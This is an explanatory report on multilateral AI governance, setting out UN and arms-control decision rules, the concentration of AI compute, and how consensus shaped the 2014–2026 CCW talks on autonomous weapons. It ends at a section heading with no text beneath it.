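# Multilateral forums for AI governance and the limits of the United Nations and arms control institutions

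## The institutions, their decision rules and what they can produce

Multilateral governance of artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort by groups of three or more states to agree on how they and the companies under their jurisdiction will build and use AI. This work takes place at the United Nations (UN), under treaties and agencies that states created to limit weapons, and in newer forums devoted to AI alone. States founded the UN in 1945 and negotiated much of the arms control system during the Cold War, when they were concerned about missiles, mines and nerve agents.

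A multilateral forum can fail on AI for different reasons. Its procedure may let one government block all the others. The checks that weapons agreements depend on may not work for AI. Or the states that lead in AI may not want the limit under discussion, in which case a better procedure would change little. To tell these cases apart, we need to know what the institutions can do.

### What a forum can produce

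The least demanding product is a declaration, a statement of shared principles or intentions. It creates no legal duty, so a government that endorses one and then ignores it faces criticism from the others but no formal penalty. REAIM, a series of summits on military AI, issues texts of this kind. Governments can write declarations quickly because signing commits them to little, which also makes a signature weak evidence of what they will do later.

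All 193 UN members have a seat in the General Assembly. Under the United Nations Charter, the Assembly may discuss almost any question and make recommendations on it. According to the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, its resolutions are not legally binding on members, which implies that they do not bind even those that voted in favour. The exceptions concern the UN's internal affairs. The Assembly approves the budget and divides the cost among members, and a member two full years behind on its payments can lose its vote. The Assembly can also create bodies, but they have no more authority over states than it has. In 2025 it created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel), whose 40 experts assess evidence but do not recommend policy.

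A treaty is legally binding under international law on the states that join it. Negotiators adopt a text, governments sign it, and each then ratifies it, usually after a domestic procedure such as a parliamentary vote. A state that has signed but not ratified has only a limited duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. A state can therefore help write a treaty and vote for it without ever taking on substantial obligations under it.

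States can also found a standing organisation with a budget, a staff and regular meetings, such as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Under the OPCW's *Rules of Procedure of the Conference of the States Parties* (2013), its members meet every year unless they decide otherwise. An organisation's founding agreement determines what its members owe. They may owe only annual dues, or also regular reports and access for inspectors, so the word "organisation" in a body's title doesn't indicate its powers.

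### Three decision rules

Consensus is a decision rule under which a meeting adopts a text only if no participating state formally objects. It differs from unanimity because nobody has to vote yes. According to InforMEA, a UN portal on environmental treaties, the chair usually judges that agreement is near, asks whether there is consensus and, hearing no objection, declares the matter decided. A delegation that dislikes a text can let it pass by staying silent or block it by objecting, so each delegation in effect has a veto.

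Majority voting removes a single state's power to block a decision. In the General Assembly, each state has one vote, and most decisions need a simple majority of the members present and voting. Important questions, including recommendations on international peace and security, need a two-thirds majority. The Assembly often adopts texts by consensus but does not have to, so if a state objects, the Assembly votes and the text may still pass.

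The Security Council has 15 members, five of them permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. A substantive decision needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from a permanent member. The United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required* explains that a permanent member with doubts about a text can abstain without blocking it. The veto matters more here than elsewhere in the UN because the Charter commits all UN members to carry out the Council's decisions. The Charter also makes the Council responsible for drawing up plans to regulate armaments, but the Council must submit those plans to the members and cannot impose them.

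Two Geneva bodies work by consensus. Talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated, take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The CCW's consensus rule rests more on practice than on text. In the CCW Third Review Conference's *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006), the rule on decisions only refers to Article 8 of the Convention. When the parties adopted those rules, the conference president noted that they had always worked by consensus and "had not taken any decision by vote", according to the CCW Third Review Conference's *Summary Record of the 1st Meeting* (2007). The consensus requirement is firmer for the expert group on autonomous weapons, because its mandate, reproduced by the CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties (2025), requires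 it to work and adopt its report by consensus.

The practice also applies to procedure. In November 2024 the CCW had to hold its annual meeting informally because Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only with restrictions on observers, according to Varella's (2024) account for the campaign group Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*.

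The other consensus body is the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum of 65 states. Its written rules require it to conduct its work and make its decisions by consensus.

| Body | Decision rule | Who can stop a decision | What a decision does |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly (193 states) | Simple majority; two-thirds on important questions | Half of those voting; just over a third on important questions | Recommends action to states; settles the UN's own budget and bodies |
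| Security Council (15 states) | Nine votes, with no permanent member against | Any one permanent member, or seven members together | Can bind every UN member |
| CCW (128 parties) | Consensus, by settled practice | Any party taking part | Can add a protocol, which binds the states that join it |
| Conference on Disarmament (65 states) | Consensus, by written rule | Any member | Can negotiate a treaty text, which binds the states that later join it |

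*The entry for the Security Council leaves out procedural questions, on which nine votes suffice and no veto applies.*

The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, shows how a decision rule can determine whether a treaty is adopted. The negotiating conference had to adopt the text by consensus, and it failed when Syria, Iran and North Korea objected on 28 March. *What is the Meaning of “Consensus” in International Decision Making?*, a legal commentary on the episode, recounts that the General Assembly adopted the treaty days later by 154 votes to three, with 23 abstentions. Voting allowed the treaty to be adopted despite the three states' objections, but it could not make them join.

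Consensus lets any member block a negotiation, but whether a member does so depends on what it wants, so the rule alone does not explain every stalled negotiation. The Conference on Disarmament negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention by consensus a few years before the nuclear test ban treaty of 1996. Under the same rule, no programme of work there has moved forward since that treaty, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Conference on Disarmament*.

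### The four steps of arms control

An arms control regime consists of agreed limits on weapons or their ingredients and the bodies that list, count, inspect or license those items. The more demanding regimes follow a common sequence of steps, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the OPCW administers, includes every step.

The parties first define what the treaty covers. This is difficult for chemicals because some substances that can kill are also ordinary industrial inputs. The Convention therefore defines a chemical weapon largely by purpose. A toxic chemical counts as one unless its owner intends it for a permitted use, such as industry or medicine, and holds it in types and amounts that fit that use. Separate lists name the chemicals that need the closest monitoring.

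Next, each state declares what it has. A new member of the Convention must declare its stockpiles and relevant facilities within 30 days. Under nuclear regimes, states declare kilograms of uranium and plutonium, and under missile treaties they declare numbers of launchers and warheads. These declarations give the other parties a baseline.

OPCW inspectors test that baseline by visiting declared sites and comparing what they find with what the state reported. This is the core of verification, the means by which one state checks that another is keeping an agreement. It depends on the earlier work because objects must be defined before they can be counted, and counted before inspectors can check the count.

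OPCW members can respond to a violation by suspending the violator's rights and recommending joint measures, and they can bring the most serious cases to the General Assembly and the Security Council. Only the Security Council can require all UN members to cut economic relations with a state, and any permanent member can veto such a measure to protect itself or an ally.

Many agreements never establish an inspectorate. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) sets rules on the use of particular weapons but has no inspectors to check compliance. In 2006, a quarter of a century after its adoption, its parties were still looking for a way to deal with compliance, and the Third Review Conference heard that their expert group had found no consensus.

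### Four features of AI

AI differs from most objects of arms control in ways that affect each of these steps. First, civilian and military users share the same systems and chips. A general-purpose model that summarises insurance claims can also summarise intelligence reports, and a system that detects crop disease in aerial images has much in common with one that detects vehicles. Chemical regulators also face the problem of dual use, but they can look for stockpiles and munitions. The only difference between civilian and military AI may be who is using a program and what they ask it to do.

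Private companies produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to the July preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). Firms therefore make most of the decisions about safeguards, access and release, and government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that companies' share of the computing power in its dataset rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Treaties place obligations on states, so a government that accepts a limit on AI must impose it on companies through domestic law. This gives those companies a strong reason to take part in the domestic debate.

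Software can also be copied at almost no cost, so a state that shares a model with another state keeps its own copy, unlike a state that hands over a missile. A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, and these are stored in files. Some developers publish the weights. Anyone can then download such an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI points out that the developer can neither revoke access nor monitor use. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, so they can cut a user off.

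Finally, AI capabilities change within months. The Panel cites a study that measured certain software tasks by the time a human programmer would need, and found that the length of task leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, the length grows three- to eightfold between annual sessions of the General Assembly. The measure covers software work and does not carry over neatly to other skills, but scores on other tests have also risen quickly. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the best score on the first three tiers rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. A treaty definition based on what a system can do may be out of date before enough states have ratified the treaty. The Panel has the same difficulty keeping its own evidence current. The United Nations (2026) announced the July report as preliminary, with the first comprehensive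 one due in 2027.

### Where the compute is

Compute, the processing power used to train or run AI, is the part of the technology that most resembles a weapon's ingredients. It consists of physical chips in large buildings, and nobody can download it. It is also concentrated. According to press coverage of the Panel's report, the United States and China have about 90% of it.

The 90% figure combines two shares from the report's summary, which attributes 75% of the computing power "among the world's top 500 AI supercomputers" to the United States and 15% to China. The body of the report specifies that these are the 500 largest *known* clusters, public and private, and refers to where they were located in 2025. UN News (2026) added the shares together and wrote that the two countries possess that power. The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel* (2026) described it as 90% of the compute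 that trains the most capable systems, which the report does not measure.

The Panel took its shares from Pilz and colleagues, whose dataset covers about 500 systems identified from public sources. Each system, when it began operating, had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system at the time. The researchers estimate that the dataset captures only 10–20% of global AI supercomputer capacity, though they think the split between countries is broadly representative. They counted performance in the country where each system is located, but many systems serve customers elsewhere through the cloud. Location also doesn't establish ownership, because, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* cautions, a company with its headquarters in one country may build data centres in another.

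Another problem is that the shares describe March 2025, sixteen months before the Panel published them. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), world AI compute has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. If that pace held, the total was roughly five times larger by July 2026, and around four-fifths of it was newer than the data. Pilz and colleagues themselves warned that country shares could change dramatically.

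Still, other measures show a similar concentration. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks purchases of AI chips, estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024. Of the 107 notable models the Panel counts for 2025, institutions in the United States produced 59 and those in China 35. So "about 90%" is a fair summary of where the known large machines were in early 2025, but it is a poor guide to the exact balance in late 2026 and does not show who uses the machines.

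The United States and China, which host the most computing power, are permanent members of the Security Council, parties to the CCW and members of the Conference on Disarmament, so either can block a decision in any of the three. In the General Assembly they have two of the 193 votes, but the Assembly can only recommend. A treaty on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) could go ahead without them, but on the 2025 figures its members would host at most a tenth of the computing power in the dataset.

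## How the consensus rule shaped the autonomous weapons talks

The parties to the CCW held their first expert meeting on autonomous weapons in 2014. On 21 November 2026, they agreed to spend another two years developing an "instrument" and left open whether it would be legally binding. Most had wanted to begin negotiating a treaty. Many observers blamed the consensus rule, which lets a single objection stop a decision, for this outcome. The rule limited what the parties could agree on, but it does not explain why the same few governments kept objecting.

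### From expert meetings to a draft text

The first meetings were informal. In 2016 the parties created the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to build on them, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The GGE cannot adopt a treaty. It works under a mandate, a short text in which the parties set its task, and reports to their annual meeting or to a review conference, which they hold about every five years. Governments have argued at length over the wording of mandates, because a group whose task is to "consider" a question can complete it without writing any rules.

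In August 2018, a majority of states proposed treaty negotiations, but the United States, Russia, South Korea, Israel and Australia blocked them, according to The Independent's *'Killer robots' ban blocked by US and Russia at UN meeting*. That November, the parties failed to move the subject to a higher level of discussion. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Blocks Move on Killer Robots Ban* attributes this mainly to Russia and a few other countries.

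The Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, ended similarly. By then 40 countries had called for new law. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) named Russia, the United States, India and Israel as the states chiefly responsible for preventing a mandate to negotiate it. The United States instead proposed two years of work on a voluntary code of conduct, but the proposal found little support. The objectors could therefore block the majority's plan but not win agreement on one of their own. The parties settled on a mandate to "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures over ten days of meetings in 2022.

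Russia also used the rule in procedural disputes. At a GGE meeting in 2022, it complained of discriminatory barriers to its participation and held up basic decisions for two days, until the Brazilian chair moved the talks into an informal format. This ended the recording and live broadcast of the discussions, and Russia blocked a request to continue the broadcast, according to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups. In November 2023, Russia objected to the participation of observers. The parties held their whole annual meeting informally and negotiated its outcome behind closed doors, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*.

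Even so, the mandate they agreed at that 2023 meeting went further than the previous one. The GGE was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". It had to produce text, although nobody had settled whether the text would become a treaty, a political declaration or something else. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, combined the states' proposals into a "rolling text" and revised it between sessions. He told the preparatory meeting for the next review conference that the group had spent 30 days over three years in formal meetings on it, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of that preparatory meeting.

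### The report of September 2026

The CCW calls autonomous weapons lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) characterised them as combinations of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. This included systems for which a person had set the target's parameters beforehand.

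The rest of the text followed a two-tier approach. It prohibited autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, and set conditions on the others. Armed forces would have to keep "context-appropriate human judgement and control", for example by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a system could carry out by itself. All of this was provisional, because the delegations had agreed that no part of the text would count as having consensus until all of it did.

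The number of states in favour of negotiating a treaty based on the text rose from over 40 at the start of the GGE's March 2026 session to over 70 by the end of the week, according to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. At the same session, the US delegation refused to accept the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Belgium warned against a "consensus spree", in which delegations would keep deleting paragraphs until nobody objected. The chair already expected states to miss the UN Secretary-General's target of a binding agreement in 2026, Al-Monitor (2026) reported.

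On the last day of the final session, three diplomats told Reuters that US and Russian opposition had put the whole document in doubt, Le Poidevin reported. The GGE still adopted its report, officially on 4 September, though Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th. The final text kept measures against bias, the principle that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine, and the characterisation of autonomous weapons that the US delegation said had "long eluded" the group.

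Delegations also cut or narrowed much else. The right-hand column below draws on Human Rights Watch's account and on statements by delegations and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) to the preparatory meeting the following week.

| Subject | Rolling text, December 2025 | Final report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stages covered | Design, development and use | No reference to design and development |
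| Law that human control must uphold | International law, in particular humanitarian law | International law applicable in armed conflict |
| Ethics | Commanders give due regard to ethical considerations | No reference |
| Unforeseeable effects | No use if effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Ban not retained |
| Changes a system makes to its own mission | No significant change without human intervention | Not retained |
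| Modified weapons | Legal review if changes affect targeting or effects | Not retained |

Leaving out design and development matters because many of a weapon's flaws originate there. A rule that covers only use binds the commander, who may be unable to correct flaws an engineer built in. The dropped ban on unforeseeable effects addressed a similar problem. Commanders cannot weigh expected harm to civilians against military advantage, as humanitarian law requires, if they don't know what a system will do. The two provisions on changes dealt with systems that alter their behaviour after lawyers have approved them, which is a particular risk with machine learning.

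The change in the applicable law is harder to assess. Human Rights Watch says it was narrowed from all international law to humanitarian law alone. Several delegations, and the chair, used the phrase "international law applicable in armed conflict", which leaves some room to argue that human rights law still applies in wartime. That wording gives less protection where police or border forces use such weapons outside a war.

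Accounts of the cuts also differ on the terms predictability, reliability and traceability. Brazil told the preparatory meeting that every earlier version of the text had referred to them. But the December version contains none of these words, and Reaching Critical Will reports that participants at a January consultation had noticed their absence. Ireland traced the words to the chair's draft of 5 June 2026. They therefore seem to have returned in the first half of 2026 before being removed at the last session, so comparing the December and September versions understates what that session cut.

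Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on the changes. Austria told the preparatory meeting that "a few delegations" had proposed changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental. Neither says which government sought each deletion, but the American and Russian statements are consistent with Human Rights Watch's account. The US delegation said the group needed more time to agree on when and how states should review modified systems. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control.

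The United States gave some ground. It had rejected "human control" in March, but in September it accepted a final text that requires "control and human judgment". The word order may be part of the compromise, since "human" now qualifies only "judgment".

The report recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements, without prejudice to later discussions, and decide by consensus how the GGE should continue. It did not recommend negotiations. The ICRC thought the text mostly restated general principles and lacked operational guidance, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

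### The Review Conference of November 2026

On 29 October the General Assembly's First Committee, where all UN members discuss disarmament, voted 163 to five for a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among the nine that abstained, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*.

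The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with several proposed timetables. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to negotiate a binding protocol within one year. The United States proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument. A middle option, to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, had clear majority support early in the week, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Løvold works for Lex International, a fund that campaigns for a treaty, but his is the most detailed public account of the drafts.

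The conference could not start formal work until it adopted an agenda by consensus. On the first morning, Russia objected to the participation of observers, including the European Union and civil society organisations. The president halted proceedings before noon and was still looking for a solution six hours later. Two years earlier, according to Reaching Critical Will, Russia had argued that the rules on participation were vague and that observers had politicised past meetings. It had wanted to limit each non-governmental body to one informal statement after states had finished their business. Campaigners suspected that in 2026 Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine.

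The parties continued informally. The dispute took time from a five-day schedule, and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, later regretted that procedural disagreements had prevented any review of how states were implementing the Convention. On Thursday Russia repeatedly asked for changes to the draft final report, some in passages unrelated to autonomous weapons, according to HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. Another quarrel broke out on Friday over the exclusion of several non-member states from the talks, and Egypt's delegation shouted at the president.

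Løvold's account gives the successive versions of the mandate. By Thursday evening, every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which diplomats put around wording they have not agreed on.

| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
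| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing law, with new rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | First a "protocol"; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol"; then an instrument with binding and non-binding "elements" |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
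| By 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The majority's largest concession was giving up the word "protocol". A protocol is a treaty, whereas an "instrument" may be a treaty, a declaration or a handbook. The phrase "presumption of a protocol" would have softened the loss by making a treaty the default, which states could have departed from only by consensus. Without that presumption, the states that wanted binding rules needed consensus themselves. The mixture of binding and non-binding elements would still have guaranteed some legal obligations, but the 2:00 draft dropped that too.

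The words "prohibitions and restrictions", which echo the Convention's full title, described what the instrument would contain. Without them, a collection of good practices on testing and training could satisfy the mandate. The earlier argument over "codify" and "specify" was also about the instrument's content. Codifying law means writing down what already binds states, and Russia said that existing law was enough.

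Delegates do much the same work whether they have agreed to "negotiate" or to "elaborate": they propose text and argue over it. But a government that agrees to negotiate accepts that it is bargaining over commitments, and others can later hold it to that. Agreeing to elaborate commits it only to helping develop a document. Russia's head of delegation reportedly told others that he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

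The parties to the CCW decide by consensus mainly as a matter of practice. Writing "by consensus" into the mandate for the autonomous weapons talks makes it harder for a frustrated majority to argue that the practice should change, even though the phrase looks redundant.

### Which governments opposed a treaty

Press accounts are inconsistent about where several governments stood. According to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* and RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, the Guardian listed the United Kingdom, France, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Turkey among the states that opposed new binding law and preferred a non-binding agreement. In the same account, European and NATO states, together with China and Iran, supported a new protocol or were open to one. The United Kingdom, France and Germany are European members of NATO, so both descriptions cannot be right for them.

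The United Nations transcript shows that their official statements at the September meeting were more guarded than either description. France said the new mandate "could be" one for negotiating an instrument, but that France would work towards whatever could achieve consensus. In November it was seeking support for a combination of binding and non-binding provisions. Germany spoke of work on a "meaningful instrument" without asking for negotiations or saying whether the instrument should be binding. It had also joined Belgium, France and Singapore in writing a paper on the options. The United Kingdom wanted a mandate that built on the report and could win broad support, and took no position on a treaty.

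China told the meeting that it supported continuing to develop rules within the Convention and hoped for a "mutually acceptable" mandate. In 2021 Human Rights Watch counted China among the 40 countries in favour of new law, though China supported only a ban on use. It then abstained in October 2026. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations described China's position to AFP as a "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

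In these statements, France was open to negotiating, while Germany, the United Kingdom and China avoided committing themselves. The statements therefore don't support an unqualified claim that France, Germany and the United Kingdom opposed binding law, or that China favoured it. However, they came two months before the conference, and delegations may have spoken differently in closed meetings.

The conduct of the United States is also disputed. Løvold blames it, along with Russia, for weakening the text. Diplomats told the Guardian that the Russians had obstructed the talks deliberately and in bad faith, while the Americans had looked for wording that everyone could accept. The two accounts are compatible, because the US delegation was willing to put effort into the talks, having asked in September for a multi-year mandate, more meetings and expert subgroups, but its own proposal would have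 ended in a non-binding text.

### How much the rule explains

A short calculation shows why consensus can look hopeless in a body of this size. Suppose that each of 128 states accepts a given text with probability 0.99, and that each decides independently of the others. The probability that all of them accept is 0.99 multiplied by itself 128 times:

0.99^128 ≈ 0.28

A text that any one state would almost certainly accept therefore fails nearly three times out of four. The text succeeds 88% of the time if each state's probability of accepting it is 0.999, and almost never if it is 0.95. The original text would almost certainly pass a majority vote. Under these assumptions, consensus fails so often because there are so many members. With only 20 states and the same probability of 0.99, the chance that all accept is 82%.

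The assumption that a state's objections are independent of one another is weak. If each objection were a random event with a one in a hundred chance, a particular state would object at three given meetings about once in a million cases. Russia and the United States both opposed a move to treaty negotiations in 2018, 2021 and 2026. Both were developing autonomous weapons and wanted more freedom to do so, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*. Their objections followed from known interests, and more goodwill among the other parties would not have removed them.

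A better model would treat most of the 128 states as almost certain to accept a text, so that the result depends on a handful. If Russia is certain to refuse, the text has no chance of adoption in any body that includes Russia, whether it has 128 members or 20. States also react to one another. A government with doubts can keep quiet once another state has objected, so the number of open objections understates the opposition. Israel, for example, voted against the October resolution, but it did not need to block the text on the last night in Geneva because Russia was already doing so.

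The consensus rule was only partly to blame. It explains the wording of the mandate. By September, 70 of the 128 parties supported negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch, and a simple majority vote along those lines would have launched them. A two-thirds rule, with all parties voting, would have required at least 16 more supporters. The First Committee had voted on a similar question three weeks earlier under a different rule, with many of the same governments taking part, and 92% of the states that voted yes, no or abstained were in favour.

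But the vote in New York did not change any state's interests. As with the Arms Trade Treaty, majority voting in Geneva could have produced a text, but it would not have bound the states that opposed it. Russia, the United States and Israel, which voted against the resolution, face no limit because they do not want one.

The consensus rule also gave the objectors a bargaining advantage. Russia saw no need for new law, so it could tolerate a failed conference. The majority had more to fear from failure, since the GGE had completed its mandate and would have had no further task. This helps explain why the majority made the main concessions on the last night. But Russia also had a reason to avoid a complete collapse, which would have encouraged the majority to take the subject elsewhere. It had told the preparatory meeting that the CCW was the best place for the subject and that discussing it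 elsewhere would be counterproductive. This may be why Russia accepted any mandate at all.

The majority also had a procedural option it did not use. As Stop Killer Robots (2026) explained before the talks, Article 8 of the Convention lets one or more states propose a protocol in writing, and if a majority of the parties (65 or more) agree, the UN must convene a negotiating conference open to all states. Panama raised the idea in September. The 70 parties then in favour of negotiations were enough to meet the threshold, though some of them might not have wanted to force the issue against the military powers. Convening a conference would also not settle how it should adopt a protocol, so the dispute over consensus could resume there. Even so, Article 8 weakens the claim that the consensus rule left the majority with no way to start negotiations.

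### The case for consensus

Defenders of consensus argue that an agreement on weapons is of little use without the states that build them. India told the September meeting that the CCW was the right forum because it brings major military powers together with a wider membership. Singapore said many see a binding treaty as the "gold standard", but that one would hardly be effective without the states most capable of developing and operating autonomous weapons. Diplomats had made the same argument in 2021, according to Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021). Some governments that want a treaty also accept it. South Africa asked for a clear negotiating mandate but warned in the same statement against moving the talks outside the Convention.

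Consensus also protects states in the minority. States "inhabit different security realities", as India put it, and a country with hostile neighbours may depend on a weapon that others can do without. Majority voting would let those other states write the rules for it. Consensus protects small states too, since Panama has the same power to block a text as the United States.

A government that loses a vote on a treaty can decline to join it, so it does not need the consensus rule to avoid being bound. But it cannot prevent the political effect of a widely supported rule. India asked the parties to avoid stigmatising new technologies and creating parallel sets of rules, and a treaty adopted over its objections could do both. Consensus protects a minority from this political pressure, which many supporters of a treaty want to create.

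The CCW's record gives the defenders some support. The GGE agreed on a characterisation of autonomous weapons and on a requirement of control and human judgment, with Russia and the United States taking part. In 2003 the parties also adopted a fifth protocol by consensus, on clearing explosives left behind after wars. This qualifies the Guardian's observation that the CCW has produced no new law on weapons in 30 years, though the protocol did not ban or restrict the use of a particular weapon. In September, Norway cited the negotiating mandates of that period as a model for autonomous weapons. The military powers' presence has so far produced shared language on autonomous weapons but has not led them to accept a binding limit.

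### Two readings of the outcome

Nakamitsu called the November decision a "significant achievement", but conceded that it could be viewed either optimistically or pessimistically. She noted that the parties now had two years to develop an instrument and that a binding one remained possible. The Swiss president of the conference also welcomed the result, which followed more than ten years of discussion. Anews reported that the new mandate allows the GGE to recommend the instrument's legal status, including whether it should become a protocol.

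The GGE's mandates partly support the officials, because each new one brought the group closer to a finished text. In 2021 the group's task was to elaborate "possible measures". In 2023 it was to formulate "elements of an instrument" without prejudging the instrument's nature. In 2026 it is to elaborate the instrument itself and may advise on its nature.

Critics said that the parties had postponed the decision that mattered. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, complained that states had agreed only to keep talking for a fourteenth year while armies were already using the weapons. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch pointed out that states can agree a treaty in 15 months. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and urged states to find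 a way to hold the negotiations that 163 of them had called for in October.

Some of the disagreement comes from different views of what counts as success. In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, Alexander Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute attributes the impasse partly to a fixation on whether to have a binding treaty. Norway wants binding rules, but told the September meeting that a mandate should also leave room for guidelines and other practical measures. If non-binding guidance on testing or legal review would change how armed forces behave, the 2026 mandate could produce something useful without a treaty.

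For those who want legal limits, the critics have the stronger argument. Nakamitsu was right that a binding instrument is still possible, but the 2023 mandate also allowed one. The GGE would have to recommend a protocol by consensus, and the parties would then have to adopt it by consensus, so Russia or the United States could block it at either stage.

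## What happens when a majority proceeds without the major powers

States that want binding rules on autonomous weapons can write a treaty outside the CCW, under procedures that give no single government a veto. Since 1997, states have made four treaties on other weapons this way, each after a consensus forum had failed.

A majority can proceed without the major powers in two ways. In the first, a few governments invite others to negotiate outside the UN. The organisers decide who can take part, so they can ask participants to support the aim in advance, and they write their own voting rules. In the second, the General Assembly convenes a conference, or adopts a text on which a conference could not reach consensus. Every UN member can take part, including those that oppose the treaty, but supporters can outvote them. Supporters have less control over the content this way, but the result has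 the authority of a UN vote.

Neither way can bind a state that declines to join, but drafters can prevent absent states from delaying the treaty. All four treaties took effect after a fixed number of ratifications, between 30 and 50, no matter which states ratified. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty instead requires ratification by 44 named states. Several of them have still not ratified, so the treaty is not in force.

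### Four treaties

In May 1996 the CCW's parties amended their protocol on landmines to restrict, but not ban, anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or comes near them. Governments that wanted a ban met in Ottawa that October, and the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited them to return and sign a treaty before the end of 1997. Austria wrote the first draft. The final negotiations took place in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula and a nine-year delay before certain obligations applied. Under a consensus rule it could have blocked the treaty until it got both, but in Oslo it had too little support and withdrew its proposals. In December, 122 states signed the treaty, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not.

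Cluster munitions scatter many small bomblets, some of which fail to explode on impact and kill civilians later. In November 2006 the CCW's Third Review Conference could not agree to negotiate a treaty on them, so Norway announced its own talks. In Dublin in May 2008, 107 states adopted a ban. They had made concessions to keep the support of America's allies. The treaty lets members fight alongside armies that still use cluster munitions, and its definition excludes weapons with fewer than ten bomblets if each is heavy enough, can detect and engage a single target, and can destroy and deactivate itself. Several European armies owned such weapons. The negotiators exempted them partly because sensors guided them to a target, which is close to the function that many of the same governments now want to regulate.

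The CCW returned to cluster munitions in 2011, when the United States backed a protocol that would have banned only those made before 1980. About 50 states, many of them members of the new treaty, objected that it would weaken that treaty's stricter ban. The proposal failed under the same consensus rule that had stopped these states five years earlier.

The General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote after two conferences failed to reach agreement. The first ended in July 2012 after the United States asked for more time, and the second failed in March 2013 because three states objected. China abstained in the vote but joined the treaty in 2020. The United States voted in favour and signed, but never ratified, and in 2019 announced that it did not intend to do so. A state's vote on a text is therefore weak evidence of whether it will later join the treaty.

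By late 2016, the Conference on Disarmament was not negotiating, and the 2015 review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had ended without an agreed document. That December, the General Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to hold a conference on banning nuclear weapons. The conference adopted a treaty in July 2017 by 122 votes to one. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to attend, voted against it. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part, and none has joined the treaty.

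| Treaty | Forum that failed | How states adopted the text | Members, late 2025 | Notable states outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine ban, 1997 | CCW | Independent talks in Oslo | About 160 | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan |
| Cluster munitions ban, 2008 | CCW | Independent talks in Dublin | About 110 | United States, Russia, China, India, Israel |
| Arms Trade Treaty, 2013 | UN conference bound by consensus | General Assembly vote | About 115 | United States, Russia, India |
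| Nuclear weapons ban, 2017 | Conference on Disarmament; Non-Proliferation Treaty review | Vote at a conference convened by the General Assembly | 74 | All nine nuclear-armed states |

*The membership figure for the landmine ban includes states that had given notice of withdrawal but were still bound.*

### Whether states outside the treaties changed

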